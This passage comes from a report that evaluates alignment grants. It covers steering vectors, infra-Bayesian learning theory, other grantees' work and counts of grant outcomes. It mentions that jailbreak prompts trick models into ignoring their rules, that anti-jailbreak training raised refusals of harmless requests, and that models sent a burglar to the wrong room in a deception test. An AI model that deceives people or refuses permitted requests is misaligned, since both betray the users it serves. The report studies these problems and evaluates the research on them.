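If the lists had only two numbers, they might be (3, 1) for "Love" and (−1, 1) for "Hate". Subtracting the second from the first would give the steering vector, (4, 0), and adding half of it to (0, 2) would give (2, 2). The method needs no training and can use as few as two example prompts. The ordinary model continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the love vector added, it wrote, "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

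The team chose that example as the best of three attempts, but they also measured the effect more systematically:

| What they measured | Model | Ordinary | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that mention weddings, with a wedding vector | GPT-2-XL | About 2% | Over 90% |
| Average toxicity score | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 |
| Average toxicity score | LLaMA-3 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Negative film reviews continued positively | LLaMA-3 | 41.7% | 66.9% |
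| Positive film reviews continued negatively | LLaMA-3 | 13.8% | 26.8% |

Steering had a large effect on topic and a smaller but still considerable one on sentiment, but it reduced toxicity in LLaMA-3 by only 5%. When steering was used to make negative reviews positive, LLaMA-3's text became more awkward, with its awkwardness score rising from about 6 to 15, and less relevant to the original review. The team's claim to the best result on that task depends on comparing steered LLaMA-3 with rival methods on older models. On OPT, one rival method changed the sentiment more often than steering did (62% against 56%), but its text was far more awkward.

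Adding the wedding vector barely affected the model's answers to factual questions, which suggests that the change was fairly specific. The team hadn't tested whether steering harms reasoning, and some of the vectors they tried didn't work. Steering also requires access to a model's internal activations, which companies that sell models online generally don't provide.

Steering is interesting for alignment because it might let engineers change a model's goals by editing the model directly. Turner and his co-authors speculated that steering alters the mix of goals active in the model, which is close to what shard theory would predict, but the experiments don't show this. A model steered to write about weddings has changed its subject but not necessarily its goals, just as a person can talk about weddings without wanting different things. The fact that simple addition works is better evidence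 for the more modest idea that models represent features such as love and hate as directions in their activations.

### Later uses of steering

The method spread quickly. In 2024 Turner, the fund's former guest manager Evan Hubinger, and others published a paper that steered Meta's Llama 2 with vectors built from many pairs of examples. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates a model's activations, whereas Turner's team added vectors to them, and *SteerVLM* (2025) steers models that take in images as well as text. Both cite the 2023 and 2024 papers. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) also cites the 2023 paper, along with work on using steering to make models follow instructions and avoid falsehoods.

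Citations show that researchers know of an idea and that some build on it, but they are weak evidence that it makes AI systems safer. By 2025, researchers had also published papers on how unreliable steering vectors can be and on how to steer without side effects. Avoiding side effects was the problem Turner had worked on at the start of his career.

Turner's later research gives a more mixed picture of working with activations. In November 2025, as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, he described two ways to train a model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick it into ignoring its rules. One trains the model to give the same answer with or without the trick, and the other trains its activations to stay the same. Neither method uses steering vectors. Turner (2025) reported that training on answers cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%,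 but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Training on activations was less effective against jailbreaks but hardly increased those refusals.

### After the grants

Turner finished his doctorate in 2022 and had a research fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, where the LTFF supplemented his stipend. He called himself an independent researcher on the 2023 steering paper. He then joined Google DeepMind, and in his Future of Life Institute profile from his time there, he listed steering vectors, mazes and the formation of values among his interests. So the company let him continue, at least for a while, with research that the fund had paid for.

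Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026. Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, reported that he left because the company had signed a deal with the Pentagon that he thought lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He had spent months arguing for stronger restrictions. In October 2026 he told a summit organised by the Indian broadcaster NDTV that AI had a one in three chance of killing humanity within ten years, and called for companies to slow their largest training runs. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) described him as a former DeepMind scientist and did not name a new employer.

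Public records don't show whether the LTFF ever paid Turner the $220,000. In the summer of 2023 the fund had put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of grants above its threshold, but his was probably not one of them, because Habryka rated his work highly. He may also have taken the job at DeepMind before he needed the stipend. Excluding the $220,000, the reports list $121,500 in personal grants to Turner and $115,411 for the five-person team behind the original post on steering vectors.

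### How much credit belongs to the fund

| Research | First appeared | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AUP in grid worlds | February 2019 | CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| Power-seeking theorem | December 2019 | The LTFF, CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative; a US government agency supported a co-author |
| AUP in SafeLife | June 2020 | The LTFF and a job at CHAI; US government agencies supported the co-authors |
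| Steering vectors | 2023 | The LTFF; the paper itself names no funder |

AUP predates the LTFF's funding. Turner described the idea in his 2019 application, and the first paper came out before the grant. He also had a university place, a supervisor and a teaching job, so he would almost certainly have finished a doctorate without the LTFF. The early grants probably helped with the theorem and the SafeLife experiments by freeing time from teaching, but CHAI and the Berkeley charity that supports university researchers were paying for some of the same work.

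The fund's strongest claim to credit is for steering vectors. By then Turner had no university post, and the LTFF paid several people to work with him. David Udell, one of the steering vector paper's seven authors, also had his own LTFF grant. But some of the evidence came later and from other people. An author from a research consultancy ran the experiments on LLaMA-3, which Meta released in 2024, a year after the grant.

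Somebody else would probably have developed the method fairly soon. Turner and his co-authors took the term "steering vectors" from a 2022 paper that found such vectors by optimisation, which is slower, and they traced the general approach back to 2020. *Alex Turner*, a profile on the MATS website, nonetheless credits the maze project with introducing steering vectors. Another group independently published a similar method in 2023, using it to make models more truthful. Habryka himself called the steering work an "obvious thing to try", which is a good reason to want it done but also to expect that others would do it. The grant may have produced the method some months earlier, and in a simpler form that more people could use.

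The fund also took less risk on Turner's changes of direction than the list of topics suggests, because its managers could see that he had already made progress on a topic before they supported it. AUP existed before the 2019 grant, and a version of the power-seeking paper had been public for nine months before the fund paid him to study power in September 2020. Turner could start on a topic without a grant for it because a doctoral student can change problems without applying for permission. An independent researcher who lives from grant to grant has to persuade a funder first or find time between applications, and Turner was in that position only towards the end of the five years.

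## Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic research

While Turner moved towards experiments, Vanessa Kosoy kept proving theorems about idealised learners. She wants a mathematical theory of agents strong enough to prove that a particular AI design is safe. Of the work funded by the LTFF's larger grants, hers would probably take the longest to be useful. Habryka relied on references for both of her $100,000 grants, but he wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 report that the first was the grant he was most excited about in that round. By late 2026 she and her collaborators had proved a series of results about agents that face simple repeated decisions, but they had not proved that any realistic AI system is safe.

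### What a proof would be worth

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, hopes for proofs that an AI design is safe under stated assumptions. Cryptographers have similar proofs, which show that anyone who breaks a certain code must also be able to solve a mathematical problem that experts think is intractable. A thief can still get in if the user's password is a birthday, but engineers know from the proof which assumptions to check. In alignment, such a proof would replace a long chain of plausible steps, any of which could contain a mistake, with a list of assumptions to verify.

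Kosoy argues that experiments alone are not enough, because a test on one model is weak evidence about a larger model, a different design or an unfamiliar situation unless some theory connects them. She also thinks a theory helps before anyone calculates anything with it, just as understanding heat, work and entropy helps an engineer reason about engines.

Her critics can also use the comparison with engines, since people built steam engines for about a century before they had a theory of thermodynamics. But many boilers exploded in that time, and trial and error is a bad method if there may be no chance to try again after the first serious failure.

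Kosoy also argues, more ambitiously, that every basic question about agency matters for alignment. If researchers don't understand some aspect of intelligence, either an AI lacks it and is probably too weak to protect people from other AIs, or the AI has it for reasons nobody understands and is probably misaligned. The argument assumes that engineers can't make a system safe without understanding all its important abilities, which is far from obvious. It also doesn't help a funder choose between questions, because it makes them all relevant.

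### Losing a thousand guesses in a row

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. The strongest guarantees for such learners assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is on the list.

Suppose a program has to guess whether its opponent will choose heads or tails. It models the opponent as tossing a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first, and always guesses the side that has come up more often. The opponent has a copy of the program and always picks the other side. After 1,000 rounds, the program has lost every time. But heads and tails have come up equally often, so it assigns a 99.8% probability to the chance of heads being between 45% and 55%, and still predicts that it will win half its guesses.

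Alice could add her real opponent, Bob, to the list, but if each simulates the other, neither simulation ever finishes. Learning theorists call this the grain of truth problem. One proposed solution gives every agent access to the same idealised oracle, but this in effect requires someone to have designed all the agents to be compatible. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that even without opponents, an exact description of the physical world would be far too complex for any agent inside it to use.

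The standard alternative is agnostic learning, in which the learner makes no assumption about the world and only tries to do nearly as well as the best strategy in some fixed collection. This works well for some prediction problems but is often infeasible for agents that act. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that, for the repeated choices they study, the loss grows with the square root of the number of strategies. A strategy with 100 yes-or-no settings has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, so the guarantee would be useless in practice.

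### Judging a choice by its worst case

Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020. It allows incomplete hypotheses by representing each one as a set of probability distributions. The agent judges each choice by its lowest expected reward across the set.

Suppose a bet pays 1 if some event occurs, and the agent knows only that the event's probability is between 0.3 and 0.6. It can take the bet or a sure 0.4. The bet's expected value could be as low as 0.3, so the agent takes the sure payment. A Bayesian who spread their belief evenly over the range would value the bet at 0.45 and choose the bet.

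The results are less timid if the agent can also bet against the event:

| Choice | Expected value if the probability is 0.3 | If it is 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the event | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sure payment | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bet against the event | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Toss a fair coin to decide which way to bet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Tossing a coin is the best choice because each bet does well in the cases where the other does badly. The guessing program would also have won about half the rounds, whatever the opponent did, if it had guessed by tossing a coin that the opponent couldn't predict.

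People often reason with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces this idea with the Ellsberg paradox, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people will pay more for a bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this preference, but a range around one half can. This doesn't show that people are right to reason this way.

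Updating on evidence is harder with sets. Suppose theories A and B are both possible, and the agent has no probabilities for them. If a fair coin lands tails, the agent gets 1 if A is true and nothing if B is true. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between a ticket that pays 1 if B is true and a sure 0.4. Before the toss, the plan with the best worst case is to choose the ticket, which makes the bet worth 0.5 under either theory. Choosing the sure payment would make it worth 0.7 under A but only 0.2 under B. But once the coin has landed heads, an agent that considers only the remaining payments sees a worst case of 0 for the ticket, so it abandons its plan and takes the 0.4.

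Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by recording what the agent would have been paid on tails under each theory. It adds 0.5 (half of 1) for A and nothing for B. The ticket still has a worst case of 0.5 and the sure payment a worst case of 0.2, so the agent keeps to its plan. Infra-Bayesianism adds this bookkeeping, among other things, to the much older idea of using sets of probabilities.

Infra-Bayesianism weakens realizability but doesn't remove it. The agent no longer needs a complete description of the world, but at least one of its partial descriptions has to be true. If the agent believes an event's probability is between 0.5 and 0.6 when it is 0.1, it will bet on the event and usually lose. It could avoid this mistake by allowing any probability from 0 to 1, but it would then learn nothing useful about the event. Someone therefore has to find descriptions that are broad enough to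 be true but still narrow enough to guide a decision.

### From one bet to learning

An agent also has to learn which of its partial descriptions is true. Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem studies this in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses from the same options and sees a result each time.

One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips, but split them between the beach and the cinema depending on the weather, the films and the lights. The city can learn the total from experience. It plans for the worst possible split instead of trying to predict the actual one.

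Let *V*\* be the highest worst-case reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it already knew the true description. The agent's regret after *T* rounds is

*R*_T = *T* · *V*\* − E[total reward received].

Kosoy proved that for a large class of such problems, an agent can keep its regret over *T* rounds to roughly the square root of *T*, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret after a million rounds is about 1,000 rounds' worth of reward. Kosoy saw the thesis mainly as firmer evidence that infra-Bayesianism is viable.

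This standard is fairly lenient. If the true description puts the event's probability between 0.3 and 0.6, an agent that always takes the sure 0.4 has no regret, even if the event happens 60% of the time. Appel and Kosoy's partial answer is that the agent's list can also include narrower ranges. If it includes the range from 0.55 to 0.65, and the event's probability stays within it, an agent with low regret for every description on the list must earn close to 0.55 a round.

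Appel and Kosoy also improved the thesis's bound, which grew with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses. Their bound grows in proportion to that number, so with 100 dimensions it is about 100 times smaller. They extended the theory to tasks that take several steps and then start again, such as a robot repeatedly cleaning a room that people walk through. For long runs of these tasks, their bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of attempts, while the best earlier bound grew with its two-thirds power. They did not give a method that a computer could run in a reasonable time.

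Kosoy and Pathak supplied such a program in October 2026 for a special case, in which the average outcome obeys unknown linear equations. The simplest version keeps a region of average outcomes it treats as possible. It picks the option with the best worst case in that region, repeats it for *n* rounds, and averages the results to reduce noise. If the average falls outside the region, the program enlarges the region to include it. It needs to enlarge the region only about log *n* times.

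If a block of *n* rounds ends in a surprise, all *n* rounds can be wasted. In the other blocks, the remaining noise adds about 1/√*n* to the regret per round. The total regret is therefore roughly *n* + *T*/√*n*, which is close to its smallest when *n* is *T*^(2/3). For a million rounds, *n* is 10,000 and the regret is about 20,000. A more refined version brings the regret back to the square root of *T*. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so an efficient method for them almost certainly doesn't exist. They describe the paper as a small step towards the efficient learners that alignment would need.

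Kosoy's related paper *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) considers a program that watches a car and learns the laws that limit its movement, without assuming anything about the driver. The program predicts a set of possible next positions. It makes a mistake if the car ends up outside the set, or if the set includes a position that the true laws rule out. Kosoy proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes over *N* predictions must either stay below a fixed limit, grow like √*N*, or grow like *N*, which means that the program never really learns. Which of these happens depends on the kind of laws the program considers. In ordinary prediction of this type, only the first and last are possible.

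All these guarantees allow the agent to make early mistakes and recover. A thousand bad rounds in a million is excellent for traffic lights, but not if a single bad round could be fatal. Kosoy calls irreversible mistakes traps. If one of two doors kills the agent and it has no way to tell which, no learning method can guarantee low regret, because the agent can't safely find out by trying. She listed traps among the unsolved problems of her agenda in 2023, and they are much closer to what people fear from advanced AI than anything in the bandit papers.

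### Who has taken it up

Most early work on infra-Bayesianism was theoretical and came from Kosoy, Appel and a few people around them. The first attempt to build a working agent appeared in May 2026, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). The agent stores a finite set of hypotheses, updates them with the bookkeeping described above, and picks the action with the best worst case. Kairos and SPAR, a research mentoring programme, funded the fifteen-member team.

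Their agent had lower worst-case regret than standard agents in a test where some probabilities were unknown, as expected, since the standard agents weren't trying to protect themselves against the worst case. It also did well on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box, as the infra-Bayesian agent did, yields $990,000 on average, while taking both yields $11,000. These are small problems in which only what the agent has learned carries over from one round to the next, so the program shows that the mathematics can run on a computer but not that it would help a realistic system.

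The team's mentor, Paul Rapoport, had also received a grant for infra-Bayesian research from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity that works to prevent extreme suffering. Kosoy trains newcomers through MATS, using the *Learning Theoretic Agenda Reading List*. Others have taken up her research, though still within a small community of alignment researchers and their funders.

Other researchers have applied learning theory to alignment without relying on infra-Bayesianism. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies how many imperfect measures of a goal a learner must see before it does well on measures it hasn't seen. In *Learning Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute seeks to explain how training shapes a model's behavior in new situations.

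### Where the work lives now

Kosoy has a post in the mathematics faculty of the Technion, a university in Haifa, and works with Appel at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), a small research group registered in Delaware. She is therefore no longer an independent researcher in the sense she was in 2020. Vinayak Pathak, her co-author on the October 2026 paper, also lists CORAL as his affiliation.

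The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also funded her through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that aims to verify AI systems mathematically. ARIA described her project as developing formal foundations for safe AI, including regret bounds and ambiguous online learning. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, hosted the project, and the team included David Manheim, another LTFF grantee. In 2026 ARIA listed the project as closed, along with six of the other 21 in that part of the programme. The list doesn't show whether the closed projects had finished or lost their funding.

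In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal for money to hire a third researcher, Kosoy reported that the group had spent about $400,000 in the past year. The appeal raised nothing. The $400,000 came from ARIA, a donor lottery, the LTFF, MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If the LTFF was still paying its 2023 rate of $50,000 a year, it supplied about an eighth of the total.

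The LTFF can reasonably claim to have funded Kosoy before a government agency did, though it didn't sustain her work alone, since MIRI was paying half her stipend in 2023. Because few people understand her theory, she would be in a weak position if a funder pulled out, and the LTFF's share made that less dangerous.

### Too hard, too abstract, too late

Few people can judge this research, and most of those who can are probably already sympathetic to it. Kosoy has tried to widen the group with an overview of the agenda, a reading list and video lectures. Readers found mistakes in the 2023 overview. Kosoy had conjectured, roughly, that a sufficiently capable agent's behaviour determines its utility function, which would answer the old objection that even a brick maximises something. A reader asked what would happen if one slightly changed the value of a Go position that a good player would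 never reach. The best strategy would stay the same, so the conjecture was false as stated. Kosoy agreed at once and suggested repairs, and another reader argued that a repaired version might fail too. Another reader had already written what they called a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism. So outsiders can check parts of the work, but deciding whether the whole approach is worthwhile is much harder.

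The distance from neural networks is a more serious problem. Kosoy and Pathak's program has access to its reward function and a neat mathematical description of each of its hypotheses. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers that an engineer can't read as a list of hypotheses. Kosoy hopes to bridge this gap with a theory of how learners exploit the fact that the world's patterns are built out of simpler ones. The theory might explain why deep learning generalises as well as it does, or lead to competing methods with better guarantees. If it did neither, companies would have to give up their most successful technology to use her proofs, which they would be very unlikely to do.

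Even her plan for applying the theory, which she calls Physicalist Superimitation, is still a hypothesis. It is a design for an AI that would work out what its user values and act on it. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reviewer who disclosed being married to Kosoy called the design a proof of concept and expected better ideas to follow. The reviewer also thought the agenda was far more likely to help by revealing pitfalls and supplying partial tools than by producing a provably aligned AI.

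In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would come in time, because most of the work still lay ahead. She argued for adding researchers, disputing the view that extra people contribute little to alignment, and said that her agenda had many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. In a later review of the post, she still thought the number of competent researchers was the bottleneck.

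In 2023, Kosoy planned to put considerable effort into scaling up. The 2025 and 2026 papers list three researchers at CORAL, so growth has been slow, and the failed appeal suggests that a lack of money was part of the reason. Short timelines make the delay more harmful.

One reader of the overview complained that people talk about automating alignment research without thinking hard about what the automated researchers should do, and suggested that these researchers might solve Kosoy's problems. Another replied that agendas relying on automated research were a better way to reduce the risk. The first suggestion is probably the best argument for Kosoy's agenda under short timelines. It is a reason to pay her to state problems precisely rather than solve them slowly, but only if the problems are the right ones.

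### Evidence a funder could use

A funder who can't follow the proofs can still check whether specialists accept them. In 2023, Bergal and colleagues could cite only blog posts as output from Kosoy's earlier grant. Since then, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* has published the bandit work, and COLT, a leading conference on learning theory, has accepted *Ambiguous Online Learning* for 2026. Reviewers at these venues judge whether a result is correct, new and interesting to learning theorists, but have no particular reason to consider whether it will make AI safer.

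Comparing each paper with the gaps acknowledged in the previous one gives a better idea of progress. In the thesis, Kosoy hoped that later work would extend the theory from bandits to tasks with a lasting state. A year later, she and Appel did this for tasks that restart, but left open whether any efficient method could match their bound. In 2026 Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient method for some bandit problems, though the question for longer tasks remains open. A funder could have followed this sequence without reading a proof, and it compares well with Wentworth's record of missed dates.

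One weakness is that the researcher chooses the gaps. Someone could improve bounds for bandit problems for twenty years and meet every target. To guard against this, a funder could ask before each renewal for a short list of open problems and what would count as solving them, and pay an outside learning theorist to rank them by difficulty. An alignment researcher who doubts the agenda could then say which of the problems, if solved, would change their mind.

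Traps, or mistakes an agent cannot undo, would be a sensible problem to put on that list. CORAL names them among the things its work on metacognitive agents, which reason about their own thinking, should explain. A theorem about how an agent can learn safely despite traps would still be far from applying to neural networks, but a sceptic could see its relevance to safety.

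## Grants to lesser-known researchers and an attempt to count successes

Wentworth, Turner and Kosoy received 9 of the 38 conceptual grants in the fund's itemised reports. The other 29, worth about $1.2 million, went to nearly thirty people, most of them little known outside the field. The three famous researchers are well known partly because their grants worked out, so their cases can't show how well the fund chose. They would look just as impressive if the fund had backed thirty theorists and the other 27 had produced nothing.

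The other researchers are harder to track. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a researcher's project collapsed, they wrote a useful memo for ten colleagues, or they took a job and stopped posting.

### Three grants for deconfusion

In April 2019 Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, who were studying safe exploration, the limits of what an AI system can represent, and the basic terms for layered abstractions. Zhu's write-ups in the Long-Term Future Fund's April report cite no published alignment research by the three. Kunapuli had spent a summer at the New England Complex Systems Institute, then six months as chief operating officer of an AI hardware start-up he had co-founded. He left because he thought AI safety was more urgent. Srinivasan had dropped out of MIT, where he had worked on an idea that others later published independently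 as a top paper at a leading machine learning conference. He had since managed six engineers for two years. Girardo had experience with category theory, type theory, differential geometry and theoretical neuroscience.

Zhu gave nearly the same two reasons each time. He thought the research directions were promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the applicant. For Girardo, he also had a recommendation from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI researcher. Learning a lot from someone is a fair sign of their ability, but only applicants who already know a fund manager can show their ability this way, and donors can't check it.

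Zhu disclosed that Srinivasan's engineering job had been at the company the two of them founded, but no other manager added an opinion in the report. The Long-Term Future Fund handled a similar case differently a few months later, when it gave $23,000 to Stag Lynn, who also had a tie to Zhu, to build up technical skills. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a forum thread about the August 2019 round, another manager said he had written his own assessment of Lynn to accompany Zhu's. He added that the fund described a manager's conflict of interest when that manager's vote had affected the decision. A second assessment would have been more useful in Srinivasan's case, because his project was much harder for a donor to judge.

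All three write-ups in the April report end with a statement that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of the work. MIRI was not entirely independent, since it received $50,000 in the same round and one of its staff had recommended Girardo. Still, it employed some of the few people who could have judged whether a new vocabulary for abstractions was any good.

### What the commenters noticed

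The April report drew more than 180 comments. Readers argued at length about $28,000 for copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction to give to mathematics olympiad contestants, $20,000 for a woman recovering from burnout, and $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality. The deconfusion grants, which totalled $90,000, got almost no attention. One commenter who listed grants he disliked was sceptical of Kunapuli's because he thought the fund was turning into a think tank. Another, who opposed the burnout grant, cited many of Zhu's grants as bets on promising newcomers that could be worthwhile.

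Nobody objected to the tie between Zhu and Srinivasan. The closest anyone came was a commenter who had seen a complaint about managers funding their friends but didn't know which grant it was about.

One reader read the whole discussion and counted the grants that several people had doubted. He found four, worth $138,000, and none was for deconfusion. He also estimated that 20 of the 23 recommended grants had gone to projects that neither individual donors nor large foundations would otherwise have found. This estimate supports the fund's claim to be filling a gap, but it is not evidence that the projects were good.

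People seem to have argued about the grants that were easy to understand. Anyone can have an opinion on whether a teenager will read a 2,000-page fan fiction, but very few people can judge whether Girardo chose the right mathematics. The fund therefore got plenty of public scrutiny on the grants where its managers needed it least. The lack of criticism of grants like Girardo's is little evidence of their quality.

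Habryka explained in replies to commenters how the managers came to approve proposals like these. They had begun by voting on every application, but some of them felt that this favoured projects that everyone found vaguely good and nobody was excited about. Late in the round they tried letting each manager allocate 15% of the budget mostly at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed a grant. If the budget was close to the $923,150 they recommended, 15% was about $138,000, so Zhu could have funded all three grants from his share. It is unknown whether he did, and it may not have mattered, because the two methods produced lists that differed by only a couple of grants.

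Habryka also told commenters that judging a stranger took at least five extra hours of interviews and reference checks, and often ten. Without them, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. Zhu had in effect already spent those hours with people he knew. One commenter found it very unfortunate that good plans failed because nobody had time to assess the applicant. Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he wrote up, and that an endorsement from someone the managers trusted could replace personal contact. Even so, an able applicant with no links to the managers or people they trusted would still have struggled to get a grant.

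### What became of the three projects

A commenter asked what success would look like for each grant and how the fund would follow up. Habryka wanted to do follow-ups but said the managers had no time for them. He expected many grantees to apply again and planned to look closely at their past grants when they did.

That works well enough for deciding on renewals, but it is a poor way to learn which grants succeeded. People have little reason to reapply if their project went badly, or if it went well and they found a job. None of the three deconfusion researchers has another conceptual grant in the itemised reports. Within a year, the fund had also lost the person who knew their work best, because Zhu left early in 2020, as the Long-Term Future Fund mentioned when it announced two new managers that September.

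If MIRI's researchers did assess the work, the fund doesn't appear to have published the result, so it is unknown whether these grants succeeded or failed. MIRI had announced in late 2018 that it would keep much of its new research private by default, so people working close to it had less reason than most to publish. Srinivasan may have proved something useful about what a network can represent, or may have learned within a month that his approach was hopeless. A donor in 2019 could reasonably have accepted either outcome. Promising an assessment and then not giving donors the result is harder to excuse, since a page on each project would have cost very little compared with $90,000.

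### Four theorists and what they did next

Daniel Demski planned to spend the first few months of his grant finishing a joint paper with the working title "Helpful Foundations". Habryka quoted the plan and linked to a draft that Demski called very rough. The payout reports don't record whether Demski and his co-authors finished the paper, or whether they dropped one of the axioms as he hoped. The itemised reports list no further conceptual grant to him.

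Alexander Siegenfeld's work is much easier to trace because he was a doctoral student who published in journals. In 2020 he and Yaneer Bar-Yam, who founded the institute where Kunapuli spent his summer, published *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and Its Applications*. In 2022 they proposed a formal definition of complexity that depends on scale. Roughly, a system's complexity at a given scale is the number of different things it can do at that scale. The molecules of a gas can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, but the gas as a whole does very little. Soldiers marching in step act on a large scale, but with hardly any variety.

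The two physicists derived from this a condition for a system to cope with its surroundings. At every scale, the system needs at least as many possible responses as there are problems that require different ones. A thousand soldiers who can only march together could not treat a thousand different patients. The idea might apply to AI oversight, where a human who checks single actions may miss a pattern spread over thousands of them, but the papers are about complex systems in general. They closely match what Siegenfeld told the fund he would study. He would probably have written something like them without its $20,000, since he already had a university place and a senior collaborator.

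Adam Shimi's grant was meant to support him for a year while he looked for a job, and by that standard it succeeded. By the spring of 2022 he had joined Conjecture, a new alignment company in London, where he ran Refine, a programme for people who wanted to develop unusual conceptual approaches to alignment. In 2024 he co-wrote *The Compendium*, which argues at length for general readers that the race to build AGI threatens humanity's survival. The grant also paid for work on defining goal-directedness, but as Gleave expected, nobody has found a definition that everybody accepts. Whether the grant was a good use of money depends on how much one values advocacy, and the fund could hardly have predicted that Shimi would move into it.

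Logan Strohl published *Intro to Naturalism*, a series of posts explaining the observation method, on LessWrong in 2022. Strohl's three grants totaled $240,000, more than Kosoy received. The series is fairly good evidence that Strohl delivered, since only the first post existed when Habryka recommended the project. But Habryka had hoped the project would get alignment researchers unstuck, and the renewals are only weak evidence that it did. To find out, the fund could have asked Strohl's students which problems they had brought and what had become of those problems two years later.

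### From the evolution of altruism to a training method

Marc-Everin Carauleanu received the smallest of these grants. In 2021 he asked for $2,491 to write a paper or blog post on what alignment researchers can learn from evolution and cognitive science. Evan Hubinger wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's May report that he liked the question because evolution is the only known unintelligent process to have produced minds as capable as ours, and some of those minds care about others for their own sake. If researchers knew which pressures led to such care, they might learn how to produce it in machines.

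Two years earlier, the fund would have rejected Carauleanu's request regardless of his reasons, because its minimum grant was $10,000. Habryka had defended the minimum in the April 2019 discussion by estimating that each grant cost about $2,000 in staff time and other overhead. A commenter replied that a $5,000 grant could easily be worth $50,000, and suggested adding the $2,000 to the cost of each small request and judging it on its merits. By that reasoning, Carauleanu's project had to be worth about $4,500 to justify the grant.

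By 2024 he was at AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, working on a method called self-other overlap. He, Michael Vaiana and three colleagues described it that December in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. The idea comes from research on empathy, which has found that people's brains respond in partly similar ways to their own pain and to other people's. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that were the same except that one was about the model and the other about somebody else, then trained the model until its internal activity was similar for both.

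To test the result, they told the model that a man wanted to steal from its house, that one room held something valuable and another something cheap, and that the man was asking where to go. They counted an answer as deceptive if it sent him to the cheap item.

| Model | Deceptive answers before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.3% |
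| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% |

The smallest model did as well as before on a general test of ability, and the larger two did slightly worse. Agents trained in the same way in a simple simulated game also became less deceptive.

These are large effects, and anyone with the models can try to reproduce them, unlike most of the research in this section. But the test question practically invites the lie, so the results don't show that a trained model would be honest about a plan it had formed by itself. Honesty can also be harmful, as when an assistant tells burglars where the silver is.

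The 2021 study probably helped to shape the later project, since both start from the question of what makes a mind care about others. But the link to the grant is loose, because more than three years separate the two projects and $2,491 would have paid for a month or two of work at most. The fund can claim to have encouraged an unknown student early, for less than a tenth of the cost of any deconfusion grant. This doesn't show that tiny grants are the best ones, because Carauleanu's is easy to notice only now that something has come of it. The same bias favours Wentworth and Turner.

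### Sempere's count

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in June 2021 by rating all but five of the 28 grants in two early rounds, November 2018 and April 2019. He left out those five, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. The review was not fully independent, because Ozzie Gooen, who suggested it, had received $70,000 in the April 2019 round and had just served as a guest manager of the fund.

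He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and followed up on some of them, aiming to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time. When a reader asked whose expectations he meant, he said he had judged each grant by whether it achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
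|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30 to 40%, and admitted that part of him found it disappointing. He didn't explain the calculation, and the same table supports very different figures:

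| What counts as success | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations, out of all 23 | 26% | 22% |
| Beat expectations, out of the 17 with enough information | 35% | 35% |
| Met or beat expectations, out of all 23 | 48% | 41% |
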